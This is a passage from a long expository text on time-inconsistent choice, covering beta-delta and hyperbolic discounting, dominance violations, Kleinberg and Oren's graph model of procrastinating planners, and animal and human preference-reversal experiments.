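Bleichrodt, Potter van Loon and Prelec (2022), in *Beta-Delta or Delta-Tau?*, proposed this ratio as an index of time inconsistency. They compare two people with β = 1/2, an impatient one with δ = 1/3 and a patient one with δ = 2/3. Tomorrow each will choose between 25 units of utility immediately and 60 units a day later. Both will take the 25, because the 60 will then be worth only 10 to the impatient person and 20 to the patient one. The impatient person already prefers the 25 today, when 60 units the day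 after tomorrow seem equivalent to 20 units tomorrow. To the patient person they seem equivalent to 40, so only the patient person has a reason to fear tomorrow's choice.

The index is also a length of time. In another example from Bleichrodt and colleagues, a person with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.84 a month expects 60 units in month 12 but may be offered a temptation of 25 units before then. The person will take the 25 if the temptation arrives before month 7 and wait for the 60 if it arrives after month 11, and the self at month 0 approves of both choices. Between months 7 and 11, the person will take the 25 even though the self at month 0 would want to wait. They call this the vulnerable period. Changing the two utilities can move or shorten it but never make it longer than ln β/ln δ, which is about four months here.

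The same number limits the length of the detour. If D2 is on the street itself, so that t = 0, the naive condition for a β–δ walker reduces to δ^(τ − r) > β, so the number of wasted steps, τ − r, must be less than ln β/ln δ. This limit is 0.63 periods for the person with δ = 1/3, who can therefore never waste a whole period, and 1.71 for the person with δ = 2/3. For the values Laibson used to draw his curve, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, it is about 51.

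### What the theorem leaves open

Prelec's ranking does not cover every pair of discount functions. On Alice's map, the hyperbola with k = 1 allows the detour and the β–δ function does not, because D2 is a step away from the street. On a second map, D1 is one step from the start, D2 is on the street after eleven steps, and the cafe is one step beyond D2. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, a naive walker passes D1 and eats the same donut ten steps later if the cafe is worth between 6.7 and 10.1. With the hyperbola, she passes D1 only if the cafe is worth more than 39, and she then passes D2 too, since she does so for any cafe worth more than 12. Each function allows a detour that the other rules out, so neither shows more decreasing impatience than the other.

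The theorem also concerns whether dominated choices are possible for some utilities. An agent with more decreasing impatience can make such choices on at least as many maps as one with less, but it does not necessarily make them more often, or lose more from them, on the maps it encounters.

The theorem is also restricted to two stages and single rewards. Prelec left open whether decreasing impatience, or something like it, would rank discount functions when decisions have more stages. Alice's walk fits the theorem because only two of her choices matter. She could turn back at any step before the turning, but she never wants to.

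### Four Saturdays at the cinema

With more than two dates, a sophisticated agent has to predict what its later selves will predict, and this foresight can harm the agent as well as help it. O'Donoghue and Rabin show this with two examples about a cinema. Over four Saturdays, the cinema shows a mediocre film, a good one, a great one and the best one, which are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to see. The people in the examples have β = 1/2 and no other discounting.

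In one example, you have to give up one of the four Saturdays to write a report for work. The reward comes later and is the same whenever you write it. In the other, you have a coupon for a single film and cannot afford another.

| | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film missed to write the report | Mediocre (3) | Best (13) | Good (5) |
| Film seen with the coupon | Best (13) | Great (8) | Mediocre (3) |

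The naive person puts off the report on the first Saturday because missing the mediocre film means a loss of 3 now, while missing the good one next week seems like a loss of only 2.5. The corresponding losses are 5 and 4 on the second Saturday, and 8 and 6.5 on the third. Each time, the person expects to write the report the following Saturday, but in the end has to miss the best film. The sophisticated person foresees putting it off on the third Saturday. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean missing the best film, which seems like a loss of 6.5. Missing that day's film is a loss of only 5, so the sophisticated person writes the report then.

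With the coupon, by contrast, foresight leads to a worse film. The naive person plans to wait for the best film until the third Saturday, when the great film is worth 8 and the best only 6.5, and so sees the great one. The sophisticated person anticipates that choice. On the second Saturday, they would therefore compare the good film, worth 5, with the great one, worth 4 from that date, and choose the good one. Knowing this, on the first Saturday they compare the mediocre film, worth 3, with the good one, worth 2.5, and choose the mediocre one. They end up with the worst film because they know they would not wait for the best.

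O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in tasks of this kind, which a person has to do exactly once, a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences. Acting earlier helps when the cost is immediate and the person is tempted to delay, but it can hurt when the reward is immediate and the person is tempted to take it right away. In the second case, as Prelec describes it, the person is bound to give in tomorrow and so sees no point in holding out today.

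### Dominance violations under any present bias

Nobody in the cinema examples chooses a dominated option, since the worse films come sooner and the bigger sacrifices come later. O'Donoghue and Rabin's Proposition 5 is about choices that do violate dominance, though they define it differently from Prelec. For them, one course of action dominates another if it gives at least as much undiscounted utility in every period and more in some. By this definition D1 does not dominate D2, because at step 6 Alice enjoys a donut if she goes to D2 but not if she goes to D1.

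The proposition holds for every β between 0 and 1 and every δ above 0 and up to 1, and for naive and sophisticated people alike. For each of them there is some schedule of rewards and costs, and some assumption about which of the two come immediately, that leads to a violation of dominance. The proof constructs one three-period task for the naive person and another for the sophisticated one. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, these are O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples:

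| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, costs immediate | Reward 1, cost 0 | Reward 8, cost 5 | Reward 0, cost 1 | Acts in period 3 |
| Sophisticated, rewards immediate | Reward 0, cost 1 | Reward 5, cost 8 | Reward 1, cost 0 | Acts in period 1 |

The naive person passes up the free reward in period 1 because they expect a net gain of 3 in period 2. When period 2 comes, the cost of 5 is immediate and the reward of 8 counts for only 4, so the person waits again and bears a cost of 1 for no reward. This is close to Alice's story, with period 2 in place of the cafe.

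The sophisticated person would like to wait for the free reward in period 3 but knows that the immediate reward of 5 in period 2 would be too tempting, despite its delayed cost of 8. To avoid that temptation, the person acts in period 1, at a cost of 1 and for no reward, much as Beth puts up with a longer walk.

The weaker the bias, the larger the temptation must be. If the small reward and the small cost at either end are both 1, the delayed amount in the middle period (8 in the table) must exceed (β + δ)/(δ(1 − β)) in both constructions. With δ = 1, this threshold is 3 for β = 0.5, 19 for β = 0.9 and 199 for β = 0.99. The β–δ walker who is safe on Alice's original map is not a counterexample to the result, because O'Donoghue and Rabin choose the schedule to suit the person.

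### An option that nobody takes

The other half of Proposition 5 concerns options that a person turns down. Someone with consistent preferences who chooses tea over coffee will not switch to coffee because juice is also available. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that any present bias can lead to switches of this kind. Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, worked out their direction. Adding an opportunity that goes unused can make a naive person act later but never earlier, and it can make a sophisticated person act earlier but never later. (The published version is Freeman (2021), in *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation*; preproperation is O'Donoghue and Rabin's word for doing something too soon.)

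In Freeman's example, a professor extends the deadline for an assignment to the end of the exam period. A naive student expects to use the extra time well and starts later. A more sophisticated student realises that delay would now leave the work close to an important exam, and may finish sooner than under the old deadline.

Alice's detour is a reversal of the naive kind. With only the two donut stores on her map, she would eat at D1. When a cafe worth 16 is added, she passes D1 planning to have lunch at the cafe, but stops and eats at D2 instead.

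Beth can show the opposite reversal. If the cafe is worth 15 and D2 is closed, lunch there by the short route is worth 1.36 to her at the start. This is more than the 1.20 of D1, so she walks to the cafe. If D2 is open, she knows she would stop there on the short route, and the 12-step safe route is worth only 1.15. She therefore goes to D1 and eats at step 4 instead of step 10. Opening D2 changes her choice even though she never enters it.

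The difference arises because a naive person expects to use every future opportunity as they now prefer, so an added opportunity can only make waiting look better or make no difference. A sophisticated person predicts what their later self will do with the added opportunity, and waiting looks worse if they now dislike that choice. Freeman's proofs rely on this reasoning and not on any particular discount function, so they cover Alice's hyperbola as well as the β–δ formula.

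In the β–δ model, Freeman proves that anyone who underestimates their own bias will, on some set of tasks, pass up a dominating option and act later, as the naive person did in the table above. Freeman also proves that anyone who is at least partly aware of the bias will take a dominated option early on some other set. A partly naive person, who is aware of the bias but underestimates it, can therefore do both. Greater awareness does not always lead to earlier action. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that fully sophisticated people never act later than fully naive ones, but Freeman gives a counterexample for people in between.

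### Worse for whom?

Prelec writes that a dominated outcome cannot be optimal for any "temporal self", meaning the person at any one moment. For Alice this is true only up to step 4. By the time she reaches the turning, a donut at D1 would be in the past and have no value to her, so the detour makes her self at the turning better off, as well as the self who eats the donut.

Her selves don't all prefer lunch at the cafe either. If we count one self for each step from 0 to 10, nine of the eleven would rather she had lunch than a donut at D2. The exceptions are the self at the turning and the self at D2.

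Economists who study saving often use a Pareto criterion, by which one course of action is better than another only if at least one self prefers it and no self prefers the other. By that criterion, neither D1 nor the cafe is better than D2. This agrees with a result of O'Donoghue and Rabin for one-off tasks. When rewards are immediate, no alternative is Pareto better than a naive person's choice, because the self who gives in gets its favorite of the remaining options.

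Some of the choices in the cinema example do fail the test. All four Saturday selves of the naive person would rather have written the report on the first Saturday than on the last. All four selves of the sophisticated person with the coupon would rather have seen the best film than the mediocre one, although that person could not make the later selves wait. Violations of dominance in O'Donoghue and Rabin's own sense always fail the test, because if one course of action gives at least as much utility in every period, no self can prefer the other, however it discounts.

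O'Donoghue and Rabin think the Pareto criterion demands too much, since a single self can block a judgement that virtually all the others share. They prefer to judge by long-run utility, which reflects what the person would want in an imagined period before the first, with nothing to decide and all later periods weighted equally. In the β–δ model this amounts to setting β to 1. In *Present Bias* (2015), they acknowledge that economists have no agreed criterion, but point out that long-run utility and the Pareto criterion often lead to the same conclusion. They expect long-run utility to become accepted as the best single criterion.

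On Alice's map the two do not agree. Her hyperbolic discount function has no β to set to 1, but valuing the walk from far away has much the same effect. From a thousand steps before the start, lunch is worth about 2.7 times as much as either donut, and the donut at D1 is worth only 0.2 per cent more than the one at D2. By this standard, nearly all of Alice's loss comes from missing lunch. The two wasted steps that make her path a detour add very little, so she would have done almost as badly by going straight to D1.

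Judging choices by long-run utility also means overruling people who never change their minds. If the cafe is worth 12, Alice prefers D1 at the start, walks directly there and still prefers it at every step until she eats. From a thousand steps away, lunch is worth almost twice as much as the donut, so by long-run utility she has chosen badly. Accepting that judgment means giving the final say to a preference she doesn't have at any point on the walk.

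## How large the waste can grow on longer routes

Prelec's theorem covers only two-stage decisions like Alice's. Longer tasks give an agent many more chances to change its mind. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) represent each task as a graph, which lets them study all such tasks together.

### Tasks as graphs

Each node of the graph is a stage of the task, and each edge is an action that leads from one stage to another and has a cost. The agent starts at node s, has to reach a goal t and can never return to an earlier stage. At each node it compares all the paths to the goal, counting the cost of the next edge in full and multiplying the cost of every later edge by β. It takes the first step of the path with the lowest total, then plans again from the new node. This is naive β–δ discounting with δ = 1, applied to costs.

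In Kleinberg and Oren's first example, β is 1/2 and there are three paths.

| Path | Edge costs | True total | Total as seen from s | Remainder as seen from c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-a-b-t | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | – |
| s-c-d-t | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| s-c-e-t | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

From s, the path s-c-d-t seems to have the lowest total weight, so the agent goes to c. There, the edge to d has weight 8 and the edge to e has weight 2. The edge after e has weight 16, but at c the agent counts only half of that, so it switches to e. Its total is 26, which is more than the total for its original plan and more than the 20 it could have achieved.

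No agent in this model completes the path s-c-d-t, whatever its β. If β is below 2/3, the agent goes to c and then switches to e. If β is above 2/3, it follows the lowest-weight path from the start. Kleinberg and Oren prove that in any graph, agents with different values of β follow at most as many different paths as the graph has edges.

The cost ratio measures waste as the cost the agent incurs divided by the least possible cost. Here it is 26/20, or 1.3. The ratio uses undiscounted costs, so the standard is long-run utility. The agent has to reach t, so it cannot settle for a lesser reward as Alice does.

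### Akerlof's parcel

In 1991 the economist George Akerlof described how he kept putting off sending a parcel. Suppose sending it takes c in time and trouble, and each day of waiting adds a loss of x because nobody can use the contents. The graph has one node for each day, with an edge of weight x to the next day and an edge of weight c to the goal.

Sending the parcel today costs c, while sending it tomorrow appears to cost x + βc. The agent therefore waits if (1 − β)c is greater than x. With β = 1/2, c = 10 and x = 1, sending it today costs 10 and sending it tomorrow appears to cost 6. The next day the agent faces the same two numbers, so it waits until the last possible day. If that is five days later, it pays 15 instead of 10. (Akerlof's own parcel went out after some months, when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.)

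In this version, the waste grows by the same amount each day. After n days the cost ratio is 1 + nx/c, which is less than 1 + n(1 − β) whenever the agent is willing to wait. With β = 1/2, the ratio after ten days is less than 6.

The waste grows much faster if the cost of the task rises with each delay. Suppose waiting is free, but the cost of finishing is 1 today and is multiplied by 1.9 each day. With β = 1/2, finishing tomorrow always appears to cost 0.95 times as much as finishing today, so an agent that can put the task off ten times finishes at a cost of 1.9^10, or about 613. Alice's hyperbola with k = 1 gives the same result, because it also halves a cost that is one step away. A weak bias has the same effect more slowly. With β = 0.9 and a cost that grows by 10 per cent a day, the agent's final cost is 2.6 times the minimum after ten delays and 117 times after fifty.

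The agent waits as long as the daily growth factor is below 1/β, and no graph can make the waste grow faster than that. A 2018 version of *Time-Inconsistent Planning* gives a short proof. If the least cost of finishing is D, the agent chooses another path only if its perceived cost is at most D. Then β times the least cost remaining after the step is at most D, so the least remaining cost grows by a factor of at most 1/β at each step. The cost ratio in a graph with n nodes is therefore at most (1/β)^(n−2).

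### Why very large waste requires a fan

Akerlof's graph is shaped like a fan, with a row of nodes all connected to a single hub, the goal. Kleinberg and Oren prove that a graph can have a very large cost ratio only if it contains a large fan. More exactly, for any number λ above 1, if a graph with n nodes is large enough and its cost ratio exceeds λ^n, then it contains a fan whose size is at least some fixed fraction of n.

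Here, a graph "contains" the fan if the fan is a minor of the graph, ignoring the direction of the edges. This means you can produce the fan from the graph by deleting nodes and edges and merging connected groups of nodes into single nodes.

To incur an enormous cost, the agent must first reach a node from which even the lowest-cost path to the goal has an enormous cost. The least remaining cost grows by at most a factor of 1/β at each step, so the agent passes through every level of remaining cost on the way there. From the last node it visits at each level, the lowest-cost path to the goal cannot rejoin the agent's route later, where every node has a higher remaining cost. It cannot rejoin earlier either, because the graph has no cycles. These lowest-cost paths therefore form the spokes of a fan, and the agent's route is the row of nodes that they connect to the goal.

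*Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) found the exact limit. If a graph has no fan with k nodes in its row, the cost ratio is at most (1/β)^(k−2), however many other nodes there are. The first example has seven nodes, so with β = 1/2 the general limit is 2^5, or 32. Its largest fan has three nodes in the row, so k = 4 and the limit falls to 2^2, or 4. The agent's actual ratio was 1.3.

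### Abandoning a task halfway

So far the agent has had to reach the goal. Kleinberg and Oren also study a version where the agent can quit. They place a reward at the goal, and the agent always multiplies that reward by β, even when only one edge remains.

In the example, β is 1/2, the reward is 7 and the route has two edges, which cost 1 and 4. At the start, the agent halves the second cost and the reward, so the task appears to cost 1 + 2 = 3 for a reward worth 3.5, and the agent begins. After the first edge, the cost of 4 is immediate and the reward still appears to be worth 3.5, so the agent gives up. It has incurred a cost of 1 and received no reward. It would have done better not to start, and better still to finish, for a net gain of 2.

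The agent wastes its effort only when the reward is at least 6 but less than 8. Below 6 it would not start, and at 8 or more it would finish. It would also finish for a reward of 7 if the same work were divided differently, with an effort of 1.7 on the first edge and 3.3 on the second.

Kleinberg and Oren find the best way to divide a task among people whose values of β are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the task has a cost of 12 and a reward of 16, only a quarter of them will do it in a single step, but half will do it if it is split into a step of 4 and a step of 8. With the best division into four steps, the share rises to 71 per cent, and everyone who starts also finishes. Halpern and Saraf later applied the same idea to whole graphs in *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents* (2023). If the designer can split each edge into a large enough number of pieces, proportional to n, the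 cost ratio stays below a constant instead of growing exponentially.

### How removing options can help

Kleinberg and Oren's next example is a student on a three-week course with two projects to complete. A week costs her 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. The reward for completing the course is 16, and β is 1/2.

In the first week she does nothing, planning to do one project in each of the other two weeks. In the second week, doing one project now and the other in the third week appears to cost 4 + 2 = 6. Doing nothing now and both projects in the third week appears to cost 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she waits again. In the third week, the two projects cost 9 and the reward appears to be worth 8, so she drops out.

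Now suppose the instructor requires the first project by the end of the second week. The deadline removes the node where she has finished no projects after two weeks. She does one project in the second week and the other in the third, and completes the course at a total cost of 9.

Removing an option can never help a consistent agent in this way. Such an agent chooses the path that takes the least total effort at the start and keeps to it, or doesn't start if the reward is too small. Removing an edge that isn't on that path changes nothing, while removing one that is forces the agent to take a path that requires at least as much effort or give up the task. The present-biased student benefits because she would have chosen the removed option and then regretted it.

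Removing the wrong option can also do harm. Suppose an activity has a first stage that costs 3, followed by two ways to reach a reward of 16. The steep way costs 8 and then 1, and the gentle way costs 4 and then 7. With β = 1/2, the reward appears to be worth 8. At the start, the steep way appears to cost 7.5 in total and the gentle way 8.5, so the agent begins only because it expects to take the steep way. After the first stage, the steep way appears to cost 8.5 and the gentle way 7.5, so the agent switches to the gentle way and reaches the goal at a true cost of 14. The agent would never have started if the steep way had been removed, and it would have quit after the first stage if the gentle way had been.

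Kleinberg and Oren compare this to someone who starts the violin expecting to become a concert performer and ends up playing for pleasure. They also note that a designer could use such a structure to deceive people.

Tang and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a set of options whose removal gets a naive agent to the goal. This means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the graph, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Getting the agent to the goal by placing the smallest possible total reward along the way is also NP-hard. Susanne Albers and Dennis Kraft independently reached similar results. They also found a fast method for a designer who can raise the cost of edges instead of deleting them, and its solutions need at most twice the smallest reward that would work.

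In more recent work, the designer also cares which path the agent takes. In *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024), the designer can add or delete edges so that the agent performs certain tasks on its way to the goal. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an engineer who skips a thorough evaluation because a shortcut looks easier. If his team lead removes the shortcut, he chooses a different easy path that also skips the evaluation. She then exploits his inconsistency by adding a low-effort link from that path to the thorough one. He sets out on the easy path as before, but after the first step the thorough one looks easier, so he switches and completes the evaluation.

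Belova and colleagues prove that finding the smallest number of such changes is NP-hard even for graphs of treewidth 2. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and a tree has treewidth 1. The problem becomes manageable if the treewidth is small and the paths to the goal have few different total costs.

### What a sophisticated agent can avoid

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove that a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most 1/β times the minimum, however large the graph is. When β = 1/2, that limit is twice the minimum.

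The waste can come close to that limit in a task with only two dates. If finishing costs 1 today and 1.9 tomorrow, an agent with β = 1/2 waits, whether naive or sophisticated. The sophisticated agent knows exactly what will happen but gives more weight to its present self.

On longer tasks, foresight makes a large difference. Suppose there are eleven dates and the cost grows by a factor of 1.9 each time, as before. On the second-last date, a sophisticated agent would wait. On the date before that, it would act at once, because it knows that waiting would delay the task by two dates and multiply the cost by 3.61. By the same reasoning, it would act on every second date counting back from the last, including the first. It therefore incurs a cost of 1, while the naive agent incurs a cost of 613.

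If the agent collects a reward instead of paying a cost, the order reverses, as with the cinema coupon. The table shows both cases for β = 1/2. The reward also starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.9 at each date.

| | Best possible | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, in this example | 1 | 613 | 1 |
| Cost, limit for any graph | – | (1/β)^(n−2) times the least | 1/β times the least |
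| Reward, in this example | 613 | 323 | 1 |
| Reward, limit for any graph | – | At least β times the largest | Can be an exponentially small share |

The sophisticated agent takes the reward of 1 because it predicts that it would give in at the next date. If just one option is removed, that of taking the reward on the second-last date, the agent prefers to wait on every earlier date and collects 613. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that, for any k above 2 and a large enough graph, removing at most a fraction 2/k of the edges guarantees the agent at least 1/n^k of the best reward. This guarantee is weak, but far better than an exponentially small share.

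Even when only costs matter, sophistication doesn't help in every graph. Suppose an agent with β = 1/2 can pay 100 now and finish tomorrow for 1, or pay nothing now and 201.8 later. If it pays the 100, it can also choose tomorrow to put off the last payment, which then rises to 1.9. The naive agent expects to pay 1, so the first route appears to cost 100.5 and the second 100.9. It takes the first, puts off the last payment and pays 101.9. The sophisticated agent foresees the delay, which raises the first route's apparent cost to 100.95, so it takes the second route and pays 201.8.

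A larger reward can also discourage a sophisticated agent. In another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, the agent pays 3 to begin and can then finish either by paying 3 or by waiting and paying 5. With β = 1/2, it takes on the task for a reward of 9 or 11 but refuses it for 10. At 9, it knows it would never pay the 5, so it expects to finish for 3. At 10, it knows it would wait and then pay the 5, so the task no longer appears worthwhile. At 11, the reward is large enough to make the task worthwhile even with the later payment of 5.

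A designer can choose which options to remove more easily when the agent is sophisticated. If any set of deletions leads such an agent to the goal, then keeping only some single path will also work, and a fast method can find that path.

The limit of 1/β for costs holds only if the agent does not underestimate its bias at all. Suppose β is 0.5 but the agent believes it is 0.53, and the cost of finishing grows by a factor of 1.95 each day. Someone with β = 0.53 would act at once, so the agent expects to act tomorrow and waits. It reasons the same way each day, and after ten delays it incurs 795 times the least cost. An agent that overestimates its bias is safer, because it incurs at most 1/β′ times the least cost, where β′ is the value it believes. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a review by the economist Stefano DellaVigna, which finds evidence that most people underestimate their bias.

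### When the bias varies from day to day

A fixed β makes an agent put off a task at every opportunity or not at all. In *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016) instead let the agent draw a new bias each day. They express the bias as 1/β, the factor by which the agent inflates immediate costs.

Occasional days without present bias do not always prevent exponential waste. In one example, the effort of doing homework doubles each day, and a student has no present bias on a third of days and a bias factor of 3 on the rest. The chance that the homework is still undone falls by only a third each day, so the expected effort still grows exponentially.

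Whether this can happen for a given distribution depends on z, the largest value obtained by multiplying a possible factor by the probability of drawing one at least that large. If z is below 1, the expected cost ratio is at most 1/(1 − z), however long the task is. If z is 1, the ratio is at most the number of days. If z is above 1, the ratio can grow exponentially. For factors spread evenly between 1 and 3, z is 1.125, and the expected cost over ten days is at most 18 times the minimum. With a constant factor of 2, an agent's cost over the same period could reach 512 times the minimum.

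The amount of waste depends on the task as well as the bias. Gravin and colleagues prove that if the least cost of finishing never rises above its initial level, the agent incurs at most n times that initial cost over n days, whatever its bias. This bound applies to the original parcel, which is no harder to send on Friday than on Monday. Waste can grow exponentially only if delay makes the task several times more costly to finish.

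### How often real tasks have this shape

All these limits describe the worst graph someone could construct for the agent. They do not show how often people face such a graph, or how much they lose on an ordinary one.

Short tasks limit the waste. Over five steps, an agent with β = 0.6 incurs at most 7.7 times the minimum cost. It reaches that limit only if the cost of finishing grows by nearly two-thirds at every step. With β = 0.9, the limit is about 1.5 times the minimum.

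Belova and colleagues argue that real planning graphs tend to be simple, because people have to design them and carry out the plans. They expect graphs of things such as course requirements and multi-stage workflows to have low treewidth, and they doubt that any realistic agent performs hundreds of consecutive steps before reaching a goal. Low treewidth makes it easier to calculate how to guide an agent, but it does not prevent waste, since even the largest fan has a treewidth of only 2. Limiting the number of steps rules out the most extreme waste.

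Kleinberg and colleagues left open how sophisticated and partly naive agents would do on average across random graphs. We could learn about people from such an average only if the random graphs resembled the tasks people face. Any task that can be put off again each day resembles Akerlof's parcel, but the waste grows exponentially only if delay keeps multiplying the work needed to finish.

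## Experiments with animals, people and language models

One way to test Alice's story is to measure how a reward loses value with delay and see whether a hyperbola fits. Another is to shorten the wait for two rewards and see whether the subject's ranking of them flips. The most direct test is to offer the same small reward early and again later, and see whether the subject turns it down and then takes it. Most of the experiments described here measure the curve or look for the flip, and only a few offer the subject an early option like D1.

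### Pigeons and grain

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, offered pigeons two seconds of access to grain immediately or four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The birds invariably took the smaller, immediate reward. In another test, the birds first chose between two options. After T seconds, one led to the same choice as before and the other led to the large reward alone. When T was small, the pigeons kept the choice open and then took the small reward, but when T was large, they picked the option that left them only the large one.

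Hyperbolic discounting predicts this switch. If the value of grain is proportional to feeding time, the small reward is worth 2/(1 + kT) at the early choice and the large one is worth 4/(1 + k(T + 4)). The large one is worth more when T exceeds 4 − 1/k seconds. An exponential discounter that takes the small reward when T is zero would take it at every T.

*Reassessing intertemporal choice*, an article on self-control and foraging tasks, cites an estimate that a food reward loses 75 per cent of its value for a pigeon in the first second of delay. In the hyperbolic formula, that gives k = 3 per second, so the switch should come when T is about 3.7 seconds. The article also describes three experiments in which waiting brought three times as much food. Rats chose to wait 20 per cent of the time, and pigeons 3 per cent.

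Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, measured when each of six pigeons switched from a small, early reward to a larger, later one. One key gave two seconds of food after D seconds, and the other gave four seconds of food after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so taking the small reward did not bring the next trial any sooner. At D = 0.01, all six birds preferred the small reward. As D increased towards 12 seconds, all six switched to the large one, each at a value of D between 0.01 and 8 seconds.

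Ainslie and Herrnstein then brought D back down to 0.01. Four birds returned to the small reward on almost every trial, but the other two kept choosing the large one. A discount function can't explain those two birds' choices, since the delays were the same as at the beginning. The experiment took 320 sessions over 11 months, and the birds' choices may have depended on what they had learned in that time as well as on the delays.

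Learning may also explain the commitment result. A naive bird would expect to choose the large reward anyway, so it would have no reason to prefer the option that removed the small one. Rachlin and Green's birds did prefer that option when T was large, as Beth would, but they may have done so without predicting their own choices. After enough trials, a bird could learn that one key usually led to more grain than the other.

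### People asked once and people asked again

Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, looked for the same switch in people. Subjects chose between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. As the delays to both rewards got shorter, 34 of the 36 subjects switched from the larger reward to the smaller one.

This kind of reversal can appear in answers a person gives on a single day. *"Economics and Psychology"?* (Rubinstein, 2003) cites a survey by Ainslie and Haslam in which most people said they would rather have a $100 cheque now than a $200 cheque in two years. The same people did not prefer $100 in six years to $200 in eight, though the survey did not test whether they would change their minds once the six years had passed.

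Yoram Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates the two kinds of evidence. Suppose that on 1 March someone chooses between $100 that day and $110 a week later, and also between $100 on 29 March and $110 on 5 April. If they take the $100 in the first case and the $110 in the second, their preferences on 1 March are not stationary, because their ranking depends on how far off the pair of payments is. If they choose again on 29 March between the same $100 and $110 and switch to the $100, they are time-inconsistent. Alice is time-inconsistent too, because she changes her mind about the same lunch as she walks.

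Non-stationary preferences and changed choices can each occur without the other. Someone with rent due on 1 March may want cash that day but still be happy to wait in April, as planned. Someone with stationary preferences, who chooses the same way on 1 March whether the payments are near or distant, may run short of money by the 29th and take the $100. Stationarity predicts whether people will keep to their choices only if they weigh amounts and delays the same way on every date. In Halevy's experiments, at least half of the subjects kept to their earlier choices, but only three-quarters of these had stationary preferences. About half of the subjects who changed their choices also had stationary preferences.

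*Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012), by Daniel Read and colleagues, reports the kind of tests needed to check the example of Alice's walk. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one with 201 Americans. They chose between $20 in three weeks and $21 in five weeks, and chose again three weeks later, when the $20 was imminent. As many people became more patient as became less patient. Slightly fewer people took the $20 when it was immediate than when it was three weeks away, the opposite of what hyperbolic discounting predicts.

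One possible reason is that the reward was money. White and colleagues write in *Measuring Time Preferences* that experimenters turned to money in the 1980s because they could not hand out units of utility. But a person who receives $20 today need not enjoy it today. Ainslie notes that people did not reverse their preferences when experimenters paid them small sums during a session. They do reverse them when the reward is relief from a loud noise, or when money is delayed by weeks, months or years.

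Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had also tested people with food. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), they asked employees in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later, from a selection that included fruit and less healthy options such as chocolate. When the day came, they let the employees choose again, and far more picked an unhealthy snack than had a week earlier. Hunger also affected the choices, as people due to get the snack late in the afternoon chose unhealthy ones more often than people due to get it just after lunch.

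*Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) makes the most direct comparison between money and something people experience at the time. Subjects divided tedious work, such as transcribing blurred letters, between two dates. They chose once in advance and again on the first date, when part of the work was immediate. The second time, they moved work to the later date. The estimate of β was about 0.89 for work and about 0.97 for money. In Kleinberg and Oren's model, a naive agent with β = 0.89 keeps putting off a task as long as each delay raises the effort required by less than about 12 per cent. With β = 0.97, the limit is about 3 per cent.

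The snack and work experiments support the reversal more strongly than the money experiments do. In both, people made a plan for a particular day and revised it when the day came. No one in either made a dominated choice, since a person who swaps an apple for a chocolate bar on the day has not passed up a chance to eat the same bar sooner.

### Predicting when a person will switch

If a hyperbolic discount function causes reversals, then we should be able to predict from a person's own curve when that person will switch. *In search of the preference reversal zone* (Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill, 2022) reports a preregistered test of this. The researchers fitted curves to each participant's choices about hypothetical sums of £820 and £1,000, then used the curves to write pairs of questions for that participant. In the crucial pairs, the curves predicted that the participant would prefer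 the £1,000 when both sums were delayed and the £820 when it was available immediately.

Very few of the 107 participants switched choices when their curves predicted they would. In the vast majority of these pairs of questions, they took the £820 both times. They were more impatient than their own curves implied, perhaps because the delays averaged about 4 months in the first stage and about 54 months in the second. Glautier and colleagues think they might have detected the reversals with shorter delays. When the curves predicted the same choice in both questions, participants mostly made it.

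The evidence for the hyperbola was also more mixed than in the textbook account. The hyperbola predicted the second-stage answers better for 75 of the 107 people. But when Glautier and colleagues fitted the curves to all the answers together, an exponential curve with a single discount rate fit best overall.

They also allowed each amount to have its own discount rate, because people tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones. An exponential discounter with two rates can also reverse her preferences, and even take Alice's detour. Suppose a donut worth 6 loses 30 per cent of its value with each step of delay, and a lunch worth 9 loses only 15 per cent. At the start, lunch is worth 1.77 to Alice and the donut at D1 is worth 1.44, so she passes D1. At the turning, the donut at D2 is worth 4.20 and lunch is worth 3.99, so she goes to D2. We therefore could not infer from her path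 alone that her discount function was hyperbolic. An exponential discounter is certain to avoid the detour only if she discounts everything at the same rate.

### Tests that come closer to the detour

*Commitment using punishment* (1996) comes close to recording a dominated choice. Pigeons could choose a path on which taking the smaller, sooner reward brought a punishment. This was a weaker commitment than Rachlin and Green's, because the small reward was still available. The pigeons occasionally chose this path and then took the small reward anyway, so they were punished for taking a reward that the other path would have given them without punishment.

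A partly naive agent could behave like this. It would know that the small reward would tempt it and choose the path with the penalty to deter itself, but the penalty would be too weak. The birds made this choice only occasionally, however, so it may also have been a random error. An agent that follows the softmax rule sometimes takes a worse option, whatever its discount function.

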